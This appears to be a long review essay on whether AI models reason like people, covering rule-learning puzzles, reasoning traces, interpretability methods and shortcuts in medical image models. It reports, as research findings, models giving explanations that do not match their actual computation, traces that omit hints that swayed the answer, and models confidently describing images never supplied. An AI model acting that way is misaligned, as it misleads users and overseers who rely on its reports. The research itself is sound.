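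The draft goes a little too far in concluding that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference. If A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A must be bigger than C, because "bigger than" is transitive by definition. "Correct when paired with" doesn't have to be transitive, just as rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. Choosing B over F therefore requires guessing that the seven words form a ranking. GPT-4o evidently didn't make that guess, or couldn't use it, but this is different from failing to draw a conclusion that follows from what it was told. It would help to repeat the test after telling GPT-4o that the words have an order.

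A success would also have been hard to interpret, because even members of one species can give the same answers in different ways. Drake University's *Relational Learning* reports that some pigeons pass such tests by choosing the item they associate more strongly with reward, while others seem to do something else. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, impaired only the second kind of pigeon.

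For cases like these, Rane and colleagues suggest borrowing the term "functional" from animal research. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their pups and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists call this "functional" teaching because nobody knows whether the adults have any idea what a pup knows. Researchers could likewise say that a model that passes false-belief tests has "functional" theory of mind until they find out how it passes them.

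### People also fail

One objection is that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. In experiments the psychologist Gary Lupyan published in 2013, people who could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said 798 was "less even" than 400. If an LLM gave the same answers, some critics would cite them as proof that it has no concept of an even number.

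Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 LLMs on 433 short questions about everyday events. For example, if a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, is the painting now north or south of him? It is still north. People were right 71% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on questions like this one, about the compass direction of something nearby. They did slightly better (64%) when the object was distant, such as a city, although turning around makes no difference in either case.

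These mistakes were not just lapses of attention. In a second group, people who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again when it came up later, and they wrote down reasons for their answers.

Questions that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models. The researchers sorted the questions into 22 groups by topic and format. Across these groups, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how strongly Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small Google model, favoured the right answer. The model's overall accuracy was 61%.

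Some of the "errors" are debatable. In one question, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, and 79% of people chose it. Fewer than 1% did when stew replaced the coffee. But people had to choose the most likely word, and somebody who turns on a stove near a pot of stew is probably about to heat the stew. This reading would also explain why people answered differently about coffee, since they usually drink it where it is, but it can't explain the painting.

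Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and LLMs rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They suggest that pattern matching is how neural networks, including the human brain, solve problems, and that it is neither shallow nor a last resort. On this view, a reasoner responds to the whole situation, so logically irrelevant details can change the answer.

Their evidence about mechanism comes from experiments on the models' attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly when "painting" became "mountain", which shouldn't affect the answer, while others responded mainly when "north" became "south", which should. In Gemma-4-12b, switching off the heads that responded to content made the model's answers less like people's much faster than switching off those that responded to abstract relations.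 Switching off the abstract-relation heads had even less effect than switching off heads at random.

This suggests that the model's resemblance to people depends on its sensitivity to content. However, those heads tended to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may have disrupted more of the later processing, and it also reduced accuracy more. A fairer comparison would use random heads from the same layers. Nobody has done the corresponding experiment on people, so the claim about human reasoning rests on the similarity of the answers, which Hu and colleagues warn against relying on. Studdiford and Lupyan say that their results don't show that people lack abstract models of the world. A person who puts the painting to the south can usually see the mistake on reflection.

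The objection does defeat one common argument, that a model must lack an ability if an irrelevant detail changes its answer to a question. People would fail some of these questions too, possibly including some of Ullman's stories. Hu and colleagues say that people would presumably find the stories trivial, and they are surely right about the question about Mark. But if nearly everybody ignores the table under the stew, some people may well overlook a word or two about a transparent bag, and the only way to find out how many is to give people the stories.

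The defense that people make the same errors is weaker when people have taken the altered test and passed, as they did with letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets. Nor does it show that a model has the ability being tested. If people and models both fail a question, it can't be used to tell them apart. The defense also shouldn't reassure someone who wants to rely on a model's answers, since people are least likely to catch the errors they share with it.

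More accurate models can also be less human-like. On the everyday questions, GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, while people scored 71%. Both models matched the pattern of people's answers less closely than weaker models did, because they avoided many of the mistakes people made.

### What would count as human-like

A high score is poor evidence that a model works the way people do. Shared errors are better evidence, especially when the model gives the same wrong answers as people, rather than just missing the same questions. But many different methods may fail on a difficult question, as when a calculator and an accountant both get a long sum wrong.

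Researchers can learn more by checking whether the same things make a task harder for people and models. People, pigeons and monkeys that have learned a ranking find it easier to compare items that are farther apart in it. GPT-4o showed this pattern when it compared items from a list. Researchers can also compare how people and models arrive at an answer over time. In one study, both had to discover a hidden rule from evidence. Roman Feiman of Brown University told The Brown Daily Herald in *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) that both eventually find the rule or something close to it, but that the more interesting question is how similar their paths are.

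A human-like process should also carry over to new tasks where it does in people and fail where it fails in people. On transitive inference, GPT-4o showed the human pattern of difficulty with a written list but fell to chance when it had to learn the order from feedback. People should take the feedback version too, with the same instructions, before anyone concludes that GPT-4o reasons differently from them.

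LLMs learn from an enormous amount of text by and about people, so even one that closely matches people in all these respects may be reproducing human behaviour without sharing the process behind it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes an "alternatives criterion", under which a result is evidence of a process shared with people only if researchers have ruled out every other applicable explanation, using a separate check for each.

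The idea comes from neuropsychology. A low score on a memory test may mean that a patient has a bad memory, but the patient may also have been distracted or faking. To check for faking, a psychologist can show the patient pairs of items and ask which item in each pair is familiar. A patient who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer than half right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

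For LLMs, the most important alternative explanation is that the model is extrapolating from its training text. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read about a traumatic event, such as a car accident, and fell after it then read a relaxation exercise. The researchers attributed the fall to the exercise. But many published texts describe how people feel after accidents and after relaxing, so a model could produce the same scores by continuing the story in the usual way.

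Schulz and Scheuber tested this by showing the same texts to three models from other developers and asking what a person would score after reading them. The models correctly predicted both the rise and the fall, and roughly how large each was. The experiment therefore can't distinguish something like anxiety from a good guess about what people write. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked such a state, because a model that had it would give the same answers.

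They also reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced a comparable state in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had ruled out this explanation with a forecast or a similar test. (Two LLMs did the coding, and agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43.)

This criterion is hard to meet, because the better people have documented some aspect of human behaviour, the easier it is to predict, and the weaker the evidence when a model matches it. A false-belief story is a poor test by this standard, since any LLM can predict that a person will say "chocolate". The stew question probably is too, because people write about stoves and stew the same way they think about them.

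Better evidence would come from responses that people seldom write about. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which people learned to fear a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted in the same way when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to notice consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

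For theory of mind, researchers could use an agent that has never been trained on language. It could learn by trial and error to collect food before a rival does, in a game where it does better by taking account of what the rival has seen. The researchers could then move the food while the rival's view is blocked, in a way that never happened in training. If the agent acted as though the rival would look where it last saw the food, it couldn't have got the idea from a story about Sally or Sam. It might still have learned a simpler rule about where rivals look, so they would need to block the view in several new ways, and let the rival see the move in some trials.

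## What models say about their reasoning and what their internals show

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it reached them. Researchers can look for more direct evidence in what the model writes about its solution or in the network's internal activity.

### Puzzles with more than one rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, collected written rules for ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers based every puzzle on a simple idea, such as "above and below" or "same and different", and meant it to be easy for people. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC, a well-known benchmark on which AI models have overtaken people.

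The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the puzzle either as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as an image, and had to write its rule in plain English along with its grid. The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

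In one puzzle, the grid is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. One human participant wrote that rule. Claude's rule was to find the colour codes that occur least often, sort them numerically, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits all the examples and gives the right answer to the test question, but it differs from the human's rule on other rows. For a row coded 3, 5, 8, both rules give 5. For 5, 3, 8, the middle colour is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

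The table shows the results when the models could also run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids, text | Intended rule, among correct text grids | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, all image puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right. When they got a grid right and gave a rule clear enough to classify, the rule was the intended one 91% of the time. This excludes the 19% of correct grids for which the rule was missing or too unclear. If all of those were counted as unintended, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as the models'. That seems unlikely, but the possibility makes the gap between people and models less certain.

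The models also compare differently when judged by the rules they gave. According to the published percentages, o3 and Claude both gave the intended rule on about 57% of all the text puzzles, including those with wrong grids, but o3 got far more grids right. In a smaller test without Python, o3 gave the intended rule 60% of the time and Claude 59%, and o3 was again well ahead on the grids. Anyone who ranked the two by grid accuracy would have concluded that o3 was better at abstract reasoning, which the rules don't support.

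The number codes may have encouraged the models' odd rules. People who see colours can't sort them by number, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the codes would take the same shortcuts. o3 gave unintended rules for only about 4 of its 59 correct grids when it received images and could not run code, compared with about a fifth when it received text. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that the text format encouraged many of the shortcuts. The researchers' main point still holds, because other people had used scores from the same text format as evidence of human-like abstraction.

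### The right rule and the wrong grid

With images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. The models often got the grid's size wrong or put an object slightly out of place, and the researchers found such visual errors in 49% to 77% of the image answers they could assess. Reading the image was an auxiliary demand, and o3's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 29.2% when it could use image-processing software.

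All of this assumes that the written rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. Beger and colleagues think they mostly do, because the rule described the model's own grid in more than 90% of the cases they could check. (For images, they must have made allowance for misreading, since so many grids were wrong although the rule was right.)

A match between the stated rule and a correct grid is fairly weak evidence that the model used that rule, because several rules can produce the same grid. A wrong grid that follows from an odd rule is stronger evidence, since the model is unlikely to have reached that grid another way. But the required format put the rule before the grid, so a model could have solved the puzzle one way in its reasoning trace, written down a different rule, and then followed that rule to produce the grid.

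The rules also varied between attempts. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, and the model's three rules fell into the same category for only about 55% of the puzzles. A written rule is therefore better evidence about one attempt than about how a model usually solves a puzzle.

### Text that helps without describing the solution

A reasoning model's trace is much longer than a one-sentence rule, but it doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, according to Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the ConceptARC study. She told Quanta Magazine that traces do improve accuracy, but that much of the text can be removed.

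Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a trace has to make sense in order to help. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze. The training examples included traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the distance already travelled to the cell and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The trace lists every cell that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes with, so a program can check each step of a trace that a model writes.

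They trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. They trained a third group on the correct paths without any traces. The table shows how many new mazes each model solved.

| Training data | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
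| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, although they never wrote a valid trace. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the first-column score to 99.5% for the swapped-trace model and 89.6% for the correct-trace model. The swapped-trace model's traces remained invalid throughout this training.

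This result shows that a trace can help a model without describing how to solve the problem. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them, because the researchers swapped traces only in the training data, not while a trained model was solving a maze. When the model trained on correct traces solved a maze like those in training, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, under a check that rejects a trace for a single bad step.

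Valmeekam and colleagues argue that this figure should be 100% if correct answers depend on valid traces. That seems too strict, since people sometimes write down a wrong intermediate number and still get the right total. A separate experiment on harder mazes is better evidence for their view. A model solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and only about half of those solutions came with a valid trace.

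Accuracy dropped when the researchers mixed correct and swapped traces in the training data. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's group, suggests that models may benefit from the traces' consistent pattern rather than their meaning. Kambhampati compares a trace to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the words hardly matter.

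According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that models could solve some problems with strings of dots in place of a readable reasoning trace. A transformer does another round of computation for every symbol it processes, so even meaningless symbols give it more computation before it answers. The models needed special training to use the dots, and the problems were artificial, so we can't assume that ordinary reasoning models use their traces this way.

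### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a trace affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately after it, and recorded how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score for a step is

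score = ½ × (size of the change with earlier steps intact + size of the change with earlier steps altered).

For example, suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.20 when they are not. The step's score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06. Zhao and colleagues called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B.

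These percentages probably exaggerate how much of a trace is useless. The model has to answer right after the step being scored, so an early step can score close to zero because the model can't work out the answer yet, even if everything later builds on that step. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps tend to score higher.

They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and accuracy barely fell, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This test has a similar weakness, because the remaining steps may already contain the results of the removed ones, and the model might not have been able to write the remaining steps without first writing the others.

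A further experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on shortened traces, and it learned to write shorter ones. It still solved 88% of new problems from the same set correctly. Its traces fell from an average of 732 tokens (words or parts of words) to 488. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper's abstract gives 66%. So a good deal of the text was unnecessary, but probably less than the share of decorative steps suggests.

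The most worrying steps are those in which a model appears to check its work. Sometimes a model wrote a correct check and then gave a wrong answer based on an earlier mistake. Someone reading its reasoning would reasonably think the check had affected the answer, when it hadn't. Zhao and colleagues could make a model follow its own check in up to 51% of these cases by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity.

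### Hints that models don't mention

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced them. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the answers. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

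A trace that doesn't mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint, and that it mentions a hint 25% of the time when it uses one and never otherwise. If the trace doesn't mention a hint, the chance that the model used one falls only to 43%.

Developers typically reward a reasoning model for its final answer and ignore the trace, so training may not do much to make the trace match the model's actual reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training gives models an incentive to write faithful traces.

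However, a model hardly needs a trace in a hint test, because it can just copy the suggested answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when a prompt contained such a hint, usually no step in the trace had much effect on the answer. Hint tests may reveal little about long calculations that a model can't do without writing something down.

The same study examined how models arrive at wrong answers by having them repeatedly finish the problem from different points in the trace. Ordinary models had settled on the wrong answer from the start in only 1% to 3% of cases, while a reasoning model had done so in 12.4%. The reasoning model drifted gradually towards the wrong answer 59% of the time, more often than it switched all at once. If its traces had only justified answers it had already settled on, the wrong answer should have been fixed from the start much more often.

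Zhao and colleagues' results with models from 2026 also suggest that some of the text matters, since accuracy fell quickly without the high-scoring steps. A trace can therefore help someone find where a solution went wrong, as long as they confirm it by changing the suspicious step and rerunning the model from there.

People outside the companies often can't read a model's raw reasoning, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI how its model had solved the unit distance problem, he said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and anyone could look at it. The company had actually released a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

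### Reading, removing and tracing

Researchers who can access a network's internal activity don't have to rely on its written output. They mainly use three methods, and each supports a different conclusion.

Probes, like those in the studies of orbits and taxi routes, can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see whether the network's behaviour changes. A drop in accuracy shows that the network depended on that part in some way, though the damage may also have disrupted other parts. If accuracy stays the same, the network may still have been using the part, because other parts may be able to take over its work. In patching, researchers copy a component's activity on one input into the network's run on another. If the answer changes to match the copied activity, that activity carries information that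 affects the answer.

In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), a probe and an ablation led to different conclusions. Models had to continue patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk". In Llama-3.1-70B, switching off 130 attention heads that mainly responded to the repeated words lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Yet a probe of later heads still identified, with 100% accuracy, which of the eight patterns the model had seen. Someone relying on the probe alone would have expected no change in performance. The model had kept the information about the pattern but lost something else it needed for the task.

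In circuit tracing, researchers try to follow the whole path from a model's input to its answer. Anthropic's researchers do this by training a second network to imitate parts of the model. Each component of the second network tends to respond to something recognisable, such as numbers that end in 6. The researchers diagram how these components influence one another on a particular prompt, then suppress some of them in the original model to see whether its answer changes as expected from the diagram.

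A successful check of this sort is good evidence that the model used the path in the diagram. But the imitation is imperfect, and each diagram covers only one prompt. The researchers reported in 2025 that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

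When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This method also gives 95 and is how textbooks explain addition, but the tracing showed no sign that the model had used it. The model had presumably learned to add from many sums, and to explain addition from many explanations. Similarly, most adults know at once that 6 and 9 make 15 but can't say how they know it.

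A model can explain its method falsely and still be able to add. A table of 100 entries covers every pair of digits from 0 to 9, so the path for the last digit can work for numbers of any size. The researchers also found the same component active outside ordinary sums, for instance when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from its number. This is a kind of transfer, because the text contained no explicit request for addition.

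A path like this would also help explain why models do worse in base 9. In that base, 44 plus 58 is 113, which ends in 3, but a table learned from base-10 sums would give a last digit of 2. This explanation is tentative, since nobody traced GPT-4 while it did those sums.

### Many small rules

Other models seem to do arithmetic by combining a larger number of partial rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a 2024 paper by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, examined several openly available models, including Llama 3. Many neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fit it. None of these neurons could do a sum alone, but together they usually made the right answer the most likely one. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the model did worse mainly on sums where that pattern applied.

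In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to read the state of the board from inside a network that had learned Othello from lists of moves. When they altered this internal board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses its representation of the board than a probe alone can give.

In 2024 another group studied how the network works out the state of the board and found many separate rules that each cover a few squares. For example, one rule might be that a tile changes colour if someone has just played next to it and a tile of that player's colour lies on the other side. The network seems to have learned many special cases instead of the one general rule that a person would apply in every direction and at every distance.

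These findings make it harder to distinguish a real method from a collection of shortcuts. If the small rules cover every case, they give the same answers as a general method. If they leave gaps, the network will fail in situations that were rare in training, though its average score may barely drop. Researchers who know the rules can look for positions or sums that no rule covers and test the network on those. This is a better way to choose test questions than guessing what might be difficult.

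### Brain-like parts that the task doesn't need

Pinier and colleagues tested whether a match between a network and the human brain is strong evidence that both work in the same way. They used 17 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, and recordings of brain activity from people doing the same pattern task with icons in place of words. For each pair of patterns, they measured how much the two brain signals differed and how much each attention head's outputs differed. They counted a head as brain-like if its outputs were similar for the same patterns that produced similar brain signals.

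They scored each head separately on how much it contributed to the right answer. To do this, they patched its usual output into a prompt with a scrambled pattern and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017.

The researchers then switched off more and more heads and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of random heads.

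| Heads removed first | Largest extra drop in accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contributed most to the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| The most brain-like | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The heads in the first row mattered most, which isn't surprising because the researchers had chosen them for their effect on the answer. Comparing brain-like heads with random ones is more useful. The brain-like heads mattered somewhat more in 15 of the 17 models, so the resemblance had some relevance, but it was a poor way to find the parts the task depended on.

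A resemblance between a model's attention and people's can mislead. One group of heads attended to the odd one out in a pattern, such as "risk" among the hats, and in all 17 models their attention matched where people looked. But removing these heads did less damage on average than removing random heads. Every attention head has to attend to something, even if its output has little influence on the answer, so a head can attend to the right word without contributing much.

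This evidence has limits too. The brain data covered only eight patterns and one kind of signal, and other heads may have taken over when the researchers removed the brain-like ones. In five of the eight patterns, the odd one out was also the answer, so we can't tell whether people looked at it because it was unusual or because they needed it.

### Who brought what to whom

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) compared models with brain scans of 30 people who read 108 sentences. The sentences were divided into six sets, and those within a set shared most of their words. One set included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The researchers checked whether sentences that produced similar activity in the brain also had similar representations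 in the models.

Across all pairs of sentences, every main type of model partly matched the brain's language areas, mostly because sentences about different things use different words. The researchers then looked only at pairs from the same set, where a model has to represent who did what.

| Type of model | Correlation with the brain, pairs from the same set |
|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
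| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Separate representation for each role in the sentence | 0.070 |

Transformers did better than a model that ignores word order but worse than models with explicit roles. Differences in vocabulary hid this ranking in the full set of pairs.

All of these correlations are small. However, when a separate group of people rated how similar the sentences were, their ratings on pairs from the same set also had a correlation of about zero with the brain scans. Fodor and colleagues think this may be partly because the raters compared sentences directly, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. A low score on this measure can't by itself show that a model fails to understand sentences as people do, since people's own judgements also get a low score.

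Fodor and colleagues stress that their results don't show that transformers lack information about who did what. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other model's. They had also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the model that matched the brain best. GPT-4 could evidently work out who brought what to whom, whether or not transformers represent a sentence the way the brain does.

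## Wrong reasons found in medical systems and software agents

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which would have helped hospitals short of laboratory tests. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and examined what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

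The problem came from how the groups had collected their images. They took the 408 positive X-rays from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore separated sick patients from healthy ones perfectly.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources, but they lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from elsewhere, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

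This drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They ran this check because the Spanish images might simply have been harder to classify. The images in scientific papers may have shown unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test, regardless of how their lungs looked.

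They then mapped which parts of each image influenced the output most. These sometimes included the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. To confirm this, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another test, moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could rely on such features, but not how much they relied on them on average.

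Even a test at new hospitals can miss some shortcuts. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken anywhere, for instance, so if more men than women have the disease at every hospital, a network can use sex to help predict the disease at all of them. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is an estimate, because they did not measure how much of the half that remained at new hospitals was due to shortcuts.

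*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later searched four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, which came from computer scientists, and neither in the three collections curated by medical professionals, though those three could still contain other shortcuts. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and shortcuts were a major reason.

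### Medical questions without the images

Many current models accept images as well as text and do well on medical exams. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each question came with one or more images, which the researchers then removed. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. In many of these, the text was little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

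| Model | JAMA, with → without images | NEJM, with → without images | 175 questions that need the image, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

Guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions, and three of these models scored much higher without seeing anything. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the best response in the table.

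The answer choices seem to have helped the other models. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong choices with choices from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%. The original choices may have let GPT-5 recognise a question from its training data, or the wrong choices may have made the right one easier to guess, since exam writers pick wrong answers that resemble the right one.

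With images, the same replacement of the wrong choices raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without images, it scored 20% after the replacement, so the comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 does use images.

Changing only the order of the choices had smaller effects. Without images, GPT-5 got about 10 fewer of the 175 questions right, while o4-mini's score did not change. With images, most scores rose slightly. Differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

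In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different choice correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as a sign that models rely on brittle associations between images and answers, though they admit that the new images may have been harder to read.

The two scores also show that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question, and no answer is right for both, so its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so the image must have changed its answer on at least 35% of the questions. GPT-4o's scores were 36.7% and 41.7%, which add up to 78%, so we can't tell from them whether it used the images.

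### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

AI models may describe an image they never received instead of reporting that it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent scans and photographs, it often named serious conditions, such as heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose image fails to upload could therefore get an alarming and baseless diagnosis.

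Asadi and colleagues found that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were removed. Guessing accounts for part of this. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 71% of its original accuracy. But only one of the six benchmarks consisted of yes-or-no questions, so guessing can't explain the whole result.

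They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently contained enough clues for a top score. This is a serious flaw in the benchmark, but it doesn't show how the other models got their scores, because they hadn't had the same training.

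Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the models being compared gets right without the image. With three models, this left 240 of the 1,042 questions in a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

This method removes too many questions. If three models guessed independently among five choices, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. It also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

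*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 image questions, at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, answered correctly without the image. Some of these answers must have been lucky, because many of the questions were multiple choice. Luck is a poorer explanation for the result in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026), which found that models scored above chance on Polish medical exams when they received only the answer choices, without the question or the image.

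### What removing an input proves

If a model answers a question correctly without the image, the question did not require the image, but the model may still use the image when it has it. A doctor may guess from a cough and a fever that a patient has pneumonia, but still look at the X-ray and change the diagnosis if the lungs are clear. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

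*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, sorts each model's answers into four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. Only the second and third groups show that removing the image made a difference, and some of that difference may be due to chance. A model that was right both times may or may not have used the image when it was there.

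Replacing the image can resolve some of this ambiguity. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, mostly about whether a particular finding, such as pneumonia, was present. For the questions about findings, they then swapped in another patient's X-ray, which sometimes reversed the right answer and sometimes left it the same. A model that reads X-rays well should change its answer only when the right answer changes.

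| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers changed when the right answer stayed the same | Correct answers changed when the right answer was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

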